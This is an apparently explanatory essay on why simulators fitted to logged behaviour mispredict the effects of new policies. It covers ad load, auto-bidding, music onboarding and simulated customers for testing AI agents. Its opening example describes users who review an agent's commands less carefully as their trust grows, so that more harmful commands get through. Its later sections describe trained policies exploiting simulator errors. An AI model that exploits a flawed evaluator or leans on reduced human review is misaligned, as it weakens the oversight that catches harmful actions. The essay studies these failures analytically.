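Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 20 of them harmful, and its user reads them all and stops 16 of the harmful ones, so four get through. An improved agent proposes only 10 harmful commands per 1,000, and a simulator that assumes equally careful users predicts that two will get through. But if the user now trusts the agent enough to read only 40 per cent of its commands, they will stop about three harmful ones and let about seven through. More harmful commands then get through than with the original agent, even though the improved agent proposes half as many.

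This kind of reaction is hard to see in ordinary logs, because they record an approval the same way whether the person read the request carefully or approved it by reflex. Logging how long each request stayed on the screen would help a little, although someone may leave a request open while doing something else.

### When the reaction is small, or goes the other way

Outside Pandora, the evidence on whether ads make a service worse for its users is mixed. Since 2013 Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, who are assigned to it when they open an account and made up 0.5 per cent of all users in 2022. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared this group with ordinary users by surveying 53,166 people in 13 countries in spring 2022, about a quarter of them from the ad-free group.

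Each person received an offer of between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. The researchers acted on a random 2 per cent of the answers, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median price for giving up Facebook was $31.95 among users without ads and $31.04 among users with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a difference of $3.18, or about 10 per cent, so the result is consistent with a mild dislike of ads but not a strong one.

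Yet the users with ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. The effect at Pandora was similar. If Pandora's straight-line trend continues down to zero ads, which is outside the range it tested, its normal ad load reduced listening by about 7 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that time spent is a poor guide to how much people value the service, because ads can draw their attention elsewhere. Someone who follows an ad to a shop and buys shoes they like has spent less time on Facebook, but may be no less satisfied with it.

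However, the survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would have missed the low opinions of any users whom ads had driven away for good. At Pandora, users driven away by ads accounted for about 40 per cent of the lost listening. The study also compared normal ads with almost none, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if Facebook doubled its ad load. Four of the seven authors were employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

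Sahni and Zhang (2024) found the opposite reaction in a field experiment on a search engine that showed some of its users 17 per cent fewer ads. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, the users who saw more ads were more satisfied. Goli and colleagues report that more prominent advertising led people to use the search engine more.

A likely reason is that search ads can be useful. Someone searching for a plumber may be glad to see plumbers advertise, whereas an ad during a jazz programme is usually an interruption. But the type of service doesn't determine the effect by itself. Sahni (2015) found that showing slightly fewer ads on a restaurant-search site didn't change how much people used it.

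Estimates of how strongly users react vary just as widely. Goli and colleagues cite a study of American television by Wilbur (2008), which implies that cutting ad time by 10 per cent could increase the audience by 25 per cent. The same cut at Pandora would have increased listening by about 0.7 per cent. Part of this gap may be due to method, since Wilbur had no randomised experiment and Pandora's own logs exaggerated the effect. A firm that relied on the television figure might remove most of its ads, and one that relied on the search-engine result might add more, but neither would have good grounds for its decision until it had measured how its own users react.

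## Why does a simulator fitted to logs miss the reaction?

Economists had met this problem by the 1970s, when they were using large statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to forecast the effects of new taxes or spending plans. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these forecasts were unreliable however well the models matched the past. The models described how people had behaved under the old policy, and a new policy gives people reasons to behave differently. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

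Lucas wrote the models he was criticising in a general form:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is what the government does, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people respond, such as the share of extra income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then ran the model forward with a new series of *x*. A simulator of website users works the same way, with the ad load as *x*. Lucas objected that θ depends on the rule the government follows, so an estimate made under one rule may be wrong under another.

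One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard forecasts treated any change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a good reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit were typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would increase the equipment firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, or somewhat less if firms took time to adjust. Ignoring the reaction therefore made the forecast too low, unlike forecasts that ignore ads blindness, which are too high.

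*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces a related worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast influences the outcome it predicts. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that the models Lucas criticised were already dynamic, meaning that they track how one state leads to the next. Replacing a click predictor with a simulator that runs forward in time therefore doesn't avoid his objection.

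The critique explains why θ can change, but not by how much. At Pandora, listeners reacted so mildly that a forecast ignoring their reaction would still have been nearly right about the number of ads played. So as a general rule, it is too strong to conclude, as Lucas did about the models of his day, that simulations can in principle provide no useful information about alternative policies.

### Fitting error and reaction error

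Lucas stressed that his argument was not about errors in estimating θ. He was comparing people's true behaviour before a policy change with their true behaviour afterwards. The same distinction divides a simulator's error into two parts. Let *P*sim be the simulator's probability of moving from one recorded state to another after a given action. Let *P*old be the real probability while the logging policy was running, and *P*new the real probability once people have reacted to the new policy. Then

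*P*sim − *P*new = (*P*sim − *P*old) + (*P*old − *P*new).

The first bracket is the fitting error, the difference between the simulator and the environment that produced the logs. The second is the reaction error, the difference between that environment and the one the new policy produces.

More logs from the old policy can reduce only the fitting error. Every row comes from *P*old, so a simulator trained on unlimited rows could reproduce *P*old exactly and still have the full reaction error.

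Standard theory omits the second bracket because it assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same whichever policy is running. Researchers in performative reinforcement learning drop this assumption and study environments that respond to the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the transition probabilities as *p*π, with the policy π as a subscript. Their dependence on π adds an error term to the calculations, which is zero if *p*π is the same for every policy. The environment map is the function that assigns to each policy the environment it leads to. Lucas asked economists to estimate something very similar, namely how θ varies with the government's rule.

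The reaction error is sometimes close to zero. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's simulator for ordering stock. The simulator replays recorded customer demand, prices and supplier delivery times, which are assumed not to depend on the ordering policy, and recalculates only the stock, open orders and deliveries. If the policy orders fewer kettles, the simulated warehouse runs out sooner, but the number of people who want a kettle stays as recorded.

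This assumption is reasonable over a few weeks, since few shoppers know or care how a retailer schedules its orders. It would be less reasonable if a policy left popular products out of stock for months and customers began to shop elsewhere. An ad simulator can't use the same division, because the clicks it has to predict come from the people who are reacting.

### An example with one to five ads

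A small example shows both errors in numbers. Take a page that can carry between one and five ads, and let *a* be the number of ads. The expected number of clicks per page is

clicks = 0.05 × *a* × *s*,

where *s* is how much attention visitors pay to ads, set to 1 for people who are used to two ads a page. In the long run attention depends on the ad load:

*s* = 1 − *k*(*a* − 2), with *k* = 0.2.

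Each extra ad therefore reduces long-run attention by 0.2. This second formula is the example's environment map, because it gives the attention each policy eventually produces.

The logs come mostly from pages with two ads. The engineers also ran randomized tests in which some visitors saw one, three, four or five ads for a day. A day is too short for attention to change, so *s* was 1 throughout the logs, and visitors clicked 0.05 times per ad at every ad load. The simulator learns this constant rate, so in effect it holds *s* at 1 for every policy.

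| Ads per page | Simulator's forecast of clicks per page | Long-run attention | Long-run clicks per page | Forecast minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

An engineer who uses the simulator to find the best policy will choose five ads and expect 0.25 clicks per page. Once visitors have adapted, the page will get 0.10, the same as with two ads. Three or four ads would have produced 0.12.

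Engineers usually check a simulator by fitting it to part of the logs and comparing its predictions with the held-out rows. This check can't detect the reaction error because the held-out rows come from the same period as the rows used for fitting, when attention was 1. Suppose the held-out rows include 20,000 pages with five ads, and clicks vary from page to page like counts of independent events. The average number of clicks per page then has a standard error of about 0.0035, so it will almost certainly lie between 0.24 and 0.26, close to the forecast of 0.25. With a hundred times as many pages, the average would lie between 0.249 and 0.251, even closer to the forecast.

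A simulator that estimates logged behavior less accurately could give a better forecast. Suppose a small sample had led the engineers to underestimate clicks on crowded pages, and the simulator therefore predicted 0.18 for five ads. The fitting error would have partly cancelled the reaction error, leaving the forecast only 0.08 too high. Collecting more logs of the same kind would correct the prediction to 0.25 and raise the total error to 0.15.

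This weakness matters because researchers have often judged simulators this way. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, noted that earlier work on simulators for recommendation systems compared simulated responses with logged ones. They knew of no work that had directly examined how well the resulting policies performed. Lucas made the same complaint about economic models. They forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

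### How small errors add up

In the example, the simulator predicts an average for each ad load in one step. Many simulators instead run for hundreds of steps, and each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. A mathematical result called the simulation lemma limits how far wrong the total can go. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1:

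|*V* − *V*sim| ≤ ε*R* / (1 − γ) + γε*T* / (2(1 − γ)²).

*V* is the policy's value (its expected discounted total reward) in the real environment, and *V*sim is its value in the simulator. As before, γ is the discount factor. ε*R* is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. ε*T* is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state.

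Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are exactly right, and the L1 error is 0.01 in each step. The highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. By the lemma, the error in the simulated value is at most 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, almost half the highest possible value.

The number comes from three steps:

1. An L1 error of 0.01 means that the simulator puts 0.005 of the probability on the wrong next states, because each misplaced bit counts once where it is missing and once where it is extra.
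2. Being in the wrong state can cost at most 100 in later rewards, or 99 after discounting by one step. One step's error can therefore cost at most 0.005 × 99 = 0.495.
3. The simulator can make this error at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 100, so the total is at most 49.5.

Lobel and Parr point out that the last step overcounts. Once the simulator has put some probability in the wrong state, it can't misplace the same probability again. They derive the exact limit,

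1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε*R*) / (1 − γ(1 − ε*T*/2)),

which is about 33.1 for the same numbers. So 49.5 is a valid ceiling that no simulator actually reaches, while 33.1 can happen.

Suppose a subscriber brings in one unit of income a day until they leave. The simulator assumes nobody leaves, but each subscriber has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaving each day. The L1 error is 0.005 for staying plus 0.005 for leaving, or 0.01. Each day the simulator correctly predicts what 99.5 per cent of the remaining subscribers do, but after 100 days 39 per cent of the original subscribers have left. With a daily discount factor of 0.99 and no end date, the simulated value of a subscriber is 100 and the real value is 66.9. If people began leaving only because of the new policy, the simulator's error would be pure reaction error, and the old logs would contain no sign of it.

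The simulation lemma applies to both fitting error and reaction error. The L1 distance between *P*sim and *P*new is at most the distance between *P*sim and *P*old plus the distance between *P*old and *P*new. If the first distance is zero and the second is 0.01, the value can still be wrong by 33.1.

The possible error depends heavily on the policy's planning horizon. The lemma limits it to 4.5 per cent (0.45 out of a possible 10) when γ is 0.9, compared with 49.5 per cent when γ is 0.99. Both limits are worst cases. Confusing two states that lead to similar rewards adds very little error, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. A good one-step score therefore doesn't guarantee a good long-run forecast, but the forecast may still be accurate.

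A robotics study shows how a simulator's errors accumulate. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested neural networks that predict the movements of a four-legged robot 50 times a second. It measured their skill as their advantage over predicting that nothing would change. Removing the smallest 30 per cent of a network's weights, a common way to make it faster, left 90 per cent of its skill one step ahead but only 39 per cent two seconds ahead. Networks trained to predict a single step were better at that task, but their error after two seconds was 2.6 times that of networks trained on longer runs of their own predictions.

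### States that are rare in the logs

The lemma uses the largest error in any state, which engineers can't measure from logs that leave some states out. Other versions use averages. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the transition error over the states that the new policy visits in the simulator, so errors in those states matter most. The held-out check averages over the states that the logging policy visited. If the two policies lead to different states, a simulator can have a small average error in the logs and a large one in the states that the new policy visits.

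*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound with two terms, one for the simulator's error on the logged data and one for how much the new policy differs from the logging policy. Collecting more of the same logs reduces only the first term, so the bound is weakest for policies that differ most from the logging policy.

The robot recording that Singh used shows how narrow logs can be. It contains 200 seconds of one robot trotting over flat ground without falling. A simulator fitted to it has no examples of what a fall looks like or which movements cause one. When Singh trained walking policies in simulators built from scratch, the policies all fell or stood still in a separate physics model of the robot. The released simulator that Singh was auditing did produce walking policies. The missing falls may not fully explain the failures, because the recording also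 had only about 0.13 per cent as many training examples as the original developers reported using. Singh also built the physics model by hand and had no real robot to test.

People's own choices leave gaps in records of their behaviour. Huang and colleagues examined Yahoo ratings of items that users had chosen themselves, and about 24.6 per cent were the top score of five. When a sample of users rated items picked at random, only 2.6 per cent of ratings were fives. People mostly rate things they expect to like, so a simulator fitted to ratings of items they chose will produce users who give high ratings far too often.

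Huang and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to ratings that were unlikely to appear in the logs. For example, a rating with a 10 per cent chance of appearing counts ten times. The correction works well if these chances are known and none of them is zero. But it only reweights ratings that were logged, so it can't fill in responses that the logs never contain.

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state leaves gaps of this kind. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) considers an operator whose system has drifted from the historical data. If the drift affects the outcome of an action the current policy never takes, updating the simulator with the policy's own results won't reveal the drift, so the operator has to try that action deliberately.

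Such trials greatly reduce the fitting error. In the ad example, the one-day tests covered all five ad loads and removed that error. They did not reduce the reaction error, because they varied the number of ads but not what visitors were used to.

### Attention is missing from the logs

The engineers in the example can't estimate *k* from their logs, even with unlimited data. While attention stays at 1, simulators with *k* = 0 and *k* = 0.2 both predict 0.05 clicks per ad. They assign the same probability to every row, so no row is evidence for one over the other. Statisticians say that *k* is not identifiable from these data.

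People's attention would change slightly even during a one-day test. If they took four weeks to get halfway to their new level, pages with five ads would average about 0.248 clicks over the day instead of 0.250. That difference is smaller than the standard error for 20,000 pages. A larger site could detect it, but couldn't tell from that average alone whether attention had changed, because the average would also be 0.248 if attention had stayed the same and the fifth ad were a little weaker than the others.

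Lucas described the same trap in the relation between inflation and output. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes general inflation for higher demand for its own goods. In simplified form,

output = normal output + *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Expected inflation is a hidden state, like attention. Suppose *b* is 1 and people have expected 2 per cent inflation for years. In data from those years, an economist sees output rise by 1 per cent with every extra point of inflation, and the relation looks stable. The economist's model therefore predicts that 5 per cent inflation will keep output 3 per cent above normal. But once people expect 5 per cent, the difference in the brackets is zero and output returns to normal. The economist could not have learned this from the data, because expectations hardly moved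 during those years.

User simulators often leave out such hidden states. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) built a simulator for JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, to help train a product recommendation policy. The simulator's state is the user's browsing history: the items shown, what the user did with each, and how long they spent on it. It does not include the user's attention or trust.

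A long history can partly substitute for a hidden state. Someone who has seen 400 ads this month probably pays less attention to the next one than someone who has seen 40, and a neural network could learn that pattern. But to learn it correctly, the network needs logs from similar people who saw different numbers of ads for a long time. Under a single ad policy, the people who have seen the most ads are mostly those who use the site most, and they differ from other visitors in many other ways. The Pandora researchers had this problem when they tried to estimate listeners' reaction without the experiment.

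Recording attention directly would help, for example by tracking the eye movements of a few hundred volunteers. Part of the reaction error would then become fitting error, just as a loss of trust would become covariate shift if the logs recorded trust. But the engineers still couldn't estimate how attention falls under five ads until some volunteers had seen five ads for months.

### Why training favours the simulator's errors

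Searching for the best policy makes all these errors more harmful, because the search tends to pick policies whose results the simulator overestimates. Suppose an engineer compares 100 page designs that would all really get 0.10 clicks per page. The simulator's forecasts are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the winning design will have a forecast of around 0.15 clicks per page, 50 per cent more than it would really get.

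Training by trial and error searches much more thoroughly, because the policy can change its action in every state and return many times to the same simulator error that raises its reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls the result simulator exploitation and traces it to a mismatch between two goals. Engineers usually fit a simulator to be accurate on average over the logged states, but a policy's real results depend on the errors along the path it takes. A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate and still be wrong about one transition that the trained policy uses repeatedly.

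Singh's tests fit this account. Singh trained each of 18 copies of the released robot simulator a little further on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 produced policies that failed, while the original had produced policies that made the robot walk.

Overestimates do more harm than underestimates, because training pushes the policy towards bad actions that the simulator overrates, whereas the policy avoids good actions that it underrates and the firm misses an opportunity. *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2025), which deals with software that bids for ad space for advertisers, notes that nothing corrects an overestimate during training, because the real data are fixed. Its method therefore trains several models on the same data and lowers the predicted reward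 wherever they disagree, so the policy has less to gain from states that the logs don't cover.

Disagreement between models is an imperfect warning even of fitting error. In Singh's tests, it ranked predictions well from more to less reliable but badly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68 per cent expected of a well-calibrated estimate. Disagreement gives no warning of the reaction error. If the engineers in the ad example trained ten models on their logs, all ten would hold attention at 1 and predict 0.25 clicks for five ads.

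Dann and colleagues propose fitting the simulator to a different target. They choose the simulator that minimises the largest gap between a policy's real and simulated value, |*V*π(*M*) − *V*π(*M*sim)|, over all policies π, where *M* is the real environment and *M*sim is the simulator. To do this, they repeatedly find the policy with the largest gap and improve the simulator there. This is a sensible way to find fitting errors before a policy exploits them. But *M* is the same for every policy in their formula, so the method as stated doesn't allow for an environment that changes in response to π.

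Random fitting errors mislead a search by chance, whereas the reaction error in the ad example does so systematically. The simulator overrates a policy of *a* ads by

0.05 × *a* × *k*(*a* − 2) = 0.01 × *a*(*a* − 2),

which is zero at two ads and grows with every ad added. The forecast grows with the number of ads as well, so the policy with the highest forecast is also the one with the largest error.

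A large forecast error can lead to a much smaller loss from the resulting decision. Lobel and Parr show that choosing the policy that scores highest in the simulator, instead of the truly best one, loses at most the sum of the simulator's errors for those two policies. Here the errors are 0.15 clicks per page for five ads and 0.03 for three, so the loss can be at most 0.18. The actual loss is 0.02, because five ads bring 0.10 clicks per page and three would bring 0.12. The site gets as many clicks as it did before the change, but its visitors now see three more ads on every page.

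## How well have simulators predicted live results?

The most direct way to test a simulator is to score several policies in it, run the same policies on live users, and compare the results. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison for ten policies at Alibaba. The policy with the highest simulated score came second to last in the live tests.

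### Ten bidding policies at Alibaba

In auto-bidding, the advertiser sets a budget, and software decides how much to bid as chances to show the ad come up. In Mou and colleagues' version, the state is the money left, the money spent and the time left. The action is the bid, and the reward is the total value to the advertiser of the displays it wins.

Their simulator replays logged auctions. Each record gives the display's value to the advertiser and the market price, the amount the advertiser had to beat. Because the records cover every auction in the replay, a standard optimisation method can calculate the best possible bids in hindsight. The simulated score is the policy's reward divided by the reward from those bids, so a score of 0.90 means the policy earned 90 per cent of what was possible.

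| Policy | Simulated score | Live A/B result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9118 | −2.50% |
| 2 | 0.8731 | +3.10% |
| 3 | 0.8656 | −3.20% |
| 4 | 0.8656 | +1.20% |
| 5 | 0.8594 | +4.30% |
| 6 | 0.8563 | +4.30% |
| 7 | 0.8535 | +4.40% |
| 8 | 0.8434 | −1.50% |
| 9 | 0.8428 | +3.60% |
| 10 | 0.8111 | +3.80% |

The policy that ranked seventh in the simulator had the best live result. The five policies with the highest simulated scores gained 0.6 per cent on average in live use, and the other five gained 2.9 per cent. Picking one of the ten at random would have given an expected gain of 1.75 per cent, whereas picking the one with the highest simulated score would have led to a loss of 2.5 per cent.

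The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.47, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Two unrelated rankings of ten policies would have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six, so the table doesn't show that policies with higher simulated scores tend to do worse live. But this result would be surprising if simulated scores predicted live performance well.

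The policies ranked second to ninth all scored between 0.84 and 0.88, so some disagreement was to be expected. A small error in the simulator or noise in the live tests could easily reorder them, and the table gives no margins of error. Policy 1's failure is harder to explain this way, because it lost money even though its lead over policy 2 was larger than the gap between policies 2 and 9. Simulator exploitation would produce this pattern, but the table can't prove that it happened.

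### A missing auction stage and fixed prices

Mou and colleagues blame two main faults in the simulator. It leaves out the first stage of the auction, and it holds market prices fixed.

About a million advertisers may compete for each display at Alibaba, and the ad system has only a few milliseconds to choose one. In the first stage it therefore makes a rough estimate of each display's value to each advertiser and keeps the hundred or so most promising. In the second stage it estimates the values accurately and runs the auction. To win a display, an advertiser has to pass both tests:

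bid × *v*₁ ≥ *p*₁ and bid × *v*₂ ≥ *p*₂.

Here *v*₁ is the rough value, *v*₂ is the accurate value, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices to beat in the first and second stages. The first stage generates too much data to simulate, so the simulator applies only the second test, and only to displays where the advertiser reached the second stage in the logs.

Suppose an advertiser that bid 2 yuan reached 1,000 second-stage auctions. At 3 yuan it might have reached 1,400, and at 1 yuan only 600, but the simulator would let it compete in the same 1,000 at either bid. The forecast is therefore too low for policies that bid more than the logging policy and too high for those that bid less. This is a fitting error, because the simulator misrepresents the auction as it was when the logs were recorded. Engineers could correct it with enough computing power.

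The fixed prices, by contrast, depend on what rivals do. The market price in the second stage is the second-highest offer. Rivals also have limited budgets, and many use their own bidding software. If a new policy outbids a rival in the morning, the rival has more money left in the afternoon, and its software may bid higher. The new policy has then raised the price, although nobody has changed the rival's software. This is a reaction error, and it can appear within a day.

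Mou and colleagues observed such price changes in a small artificial ad market with 100 advertisers. They trained one advertiser's policy and left the other 99 advertisers' bidding rules unchanged. Market prices still rose, fell or fluctuated during training, while a simulator built from that advertiser's logs kept them constant. A policy trained in the artificial market earned more than one trained in the simulator. But the simulator had both faults, so neither this comparison nor the ten live results can show how much of the difference came from each.

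Mou and colleagues stopped training in the simulator and trained on records from the live system instead. To collect varied data safely, they changed each bid slightly from what the current policy would have offered, limiting the changes to keep the expected loss below 5 per cent. In a live test on 1,300 advertisers, the changes reduced the value won by 1.83 per cent.

The first policy trained on live records, before any such exploration, obtained 3.2 per cent more value than a policy trained in the simulator. After three rounds of exploration and retraining, the advantage was 3.75 per cent. In repeats of the basic comparison with ten different random starting points, the advantage ranged from −0.5 to 3.0 per cent and averaged about 1.3. Relying on the simulator therefore lost some value on average, but the simulator-trained policy was still quite useful.

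### New listeners at YouTube Music

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. When someone first opens YouTube Music, the app shows a list of artists. The user taps the ones they like, which changes the artists that appear further down, and then presses "Done". The researchers wanted to know whether a simulator could predict the effects of new rules for choosing the artists.

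The researchers built the simulated users from two neural networks. One generates people, each with a location, a type of device and a set of favourite artists. Nobody knows a new user's real tastes, so the researchers looked at earlier users who had gone on to listen for several weeks, and treated the artists they played most as their real favourites. The other network takes a simulated person and an artist, and predicts whether the person will select the artist and whether they will stop there. The researchers connected these users to YouTube Music's actual software through test accounts, so they only had to model the people.

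They then tested a new rule that gave priority to artists the user was likely to select. The simulator had learned only from logs of an older rule. The table gives the change from the older rule, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Test | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | About 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
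| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The overlap between the simulated and live intervals is weak evidence that the simulator predicted well. The live interval for artists selected is eight percentage points wide, so a much worse forecast would also have overlapped with it, and a guess of no change would have fallen inside it.

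The figures from after the launch are a better test. The simulator was off by only 0.19 percentage points for artists selected and 0.24 for artists shown. These figures come from comparing users before and after the launch, so they are reliable only if nothing else changed their behaviour in the meantime.

The narrow intervals around the simulated results cover only the chance variation between simulated users. Simulating another million people would make the intervals narrower, but it wouldn't correct any mistake in how the networks represent people. Hsu and colleagues make this distinction and say that uncertainty about the model needs separate methods.

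The researchers also used the simulator to improve a later rule, which balanced a wider range of music against artists the user would probably select. They simulated nine settings of this balance. The simulator predicted that the best one would increase selections by 2.35 per cent over the setting then in use. In a large live experiment, the increase was 0.79 per cent, give or take 1.98.

Hsu and colleagues compared the simulated order of three of the settings with their order in the large live experiment. The orders matched for the number of artists selected but not for the number of artists shown. Three settings can be ordered in only six ways, so one match could easily be luck.

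### When Hsu and colleagues would trust a simulator

Hsu and colleagues say that a simulator like theirs can be informative about a new policy if the training data are reasonably varied and the new policy is not radically different from the policies that produced the data. The variety can come from using several policies or from users behaving in varied ways. Hsu and colleagues believe that their tests met both conditions.

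These are sensible conditions for keeping the fitting error small, but they don't reduce the reaction error. The earlier example with one to five ads a page meets both conditions, yet its simulator badly overestimated the long-run clicks from five ads.

YouTube Music users go through the artist list once, when they join, so they have no chance to get used to a new list over several months. They may get bored halfway down, but the model can learn this from logs of when earlier users gave up. The study therefore mainly tests fitting error, and its success is weak evidence about policies that people encounter every day.

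Hsu and colleagues particularly wanted to avoid live experiments on onboarding because a user who has a bad first experience doesn't get another one. Behaviour in onboarding is also easier to simulate because each user goes through it only once. Slow effects could still arise outside onboarding. A user who selects more artists may get different recommendations and listen more or less over the following year. The counts of artists selected and shown would not capture these effects.

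Hsu and colleagues also argue that underestimates may do more harm than overestimates in the long run, which qualifies the earlier point that overestimates are worse. A firm that runs a live test of every policy that looks promising in the simulator will discover which ones were overrated, but it may discard an underrated policy without testing it. This is a good argument if the live test lasts long enough to reveal the error, which a two-week test of an ad policy may not.

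### Language models as simulated shoppers

A more recent approach is to have a large language model play the user. The model receives a description of a person and a web page, and writes what the person would do next. Because these models learned from a large amount of text about people, they might respond sensibly to situations that a firm's logs don't contain.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *USERARENA*, tested this approach on data from a large Asian shopping site. Their benchmark contains 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 people. A simulated shopper can scroll through products, open a product page, add the item to the basket, buy it or leave. The researchers also had the results of a live A/B test of two policies for ranking products. They ran the same two policies on simulated shoppers, 5,000 for each policy, and calculated

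effect ratio = simulated change in click rate / recorded change in click rate.

A ratio of 1 means the simulation reproduced the live effect exactly. A ratio of 0 means the simulated shoppers did not respond to the new ranking, and a negative ratio would mean their click rate moved in the wrong direction.

| Simulated shopper | Type of model | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Small general model | 0.004 |
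| AlignUSER | Trained to imitate shoppers | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | Trained to imitate shoppers | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | Trained to imitate shoppers | 0.191 |
| STA | Trained to imitate shoppers | 0.297 |
| OPTD, the researchers' own method | Trained to imitate shoppers | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Large general model | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | Large general model | 2.154 |

All eight ratios are positive, so every simulator predicted the right direction, although 0.004 is practically no effect. But if the new ranking had raised the click rate by one percentage point, the forecasts would have ranged from almost nothing to more than two points. A firm deciding whether the gain justified the cost of the change would have reached opposite conclusions with different simulators.

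The researchers' own method came closest. It uses two copies of the same small language model. The teacher copy is given a summary of what the shopper seemed to want over the whole session. The student copy isn't given the summary, but learns to match the teacher's predictions while producing its own responses. This is meant to give the simulated shopper a consistent purpose, so that its clicks are plausible as a whole visit as well as individually.

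Accuracy at predicting individual actions was a poor guide to the effect ratio. Customer-R1 predicted shoppers' next actions almost as accurately as the researchers' method, at 31 per cent against 32 per cent, but it reproduced only 19 per cent of the policy's effect, compared with 71 per cent. Matching the overall click rate was also a poor guide. STA's simulated click rate was much further from the real one than Customer-R1's, but STA came closer to reproducing the policy's effect. A check against held-out logs would therefore have been misleading, as it was in the example with one to five ads.

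A simulator that produces human-looking sessions may not predict live results accurately either. Zhao and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated with the new method, and asked which was simulated. The annotators chose correctly 39 per cent of the time, chose wrongly 26 per cent of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. The simulated shoppers were fairly convincing, but they still understated the response to the new ranking by 29 per cent.

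All eight ratios come from a single pair of policies, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. It also doesn't state how large the recorded effect was, and a ratio becomes very noisy when the effect is small. If people click on 5 per cent of the products they see, and each simulated shopper sees 30 products, the simulated change in click rate would have a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. If the real change was 0.2 points, the ratio would then have a standard error of about 0.4, which is about as large as the difference between 0.297 and 0.713. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the method that did best on it, so an independent test with more policies would be valuable.

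### Language models as simulated customers

Developers of AI agents rely on simulated users even more heavily, because a conversational agent can't be tested without someone to reply to it. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one language model acts as the agent for an airline or a shop and another plays the customer. The customer model receives written instructions, for example to return an air purifier. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database is in the expected state.

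In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, all with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then repeated the tasks with 31 language models as customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. Its failure rate was therefore 36 per cent with people and 22 per cent with that model, so a developer who tested only with the model would have missed about four in ten failures.

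The simulated customers were easier to serve. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, the participant typed just those, and later couldn't say which order they meant. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in complete, polite sentences and finished in three. About 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The models also tended to give more details at the start and complain less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. It could plausibly explain the higher success rates, although the study didn't vary these habits one at a time to see which mattered.

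Success rates were lower with the four models specially trained to imitate users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. A simulator can therefore make an agent look worse than it is, as well as better.

### What a score of 76 means

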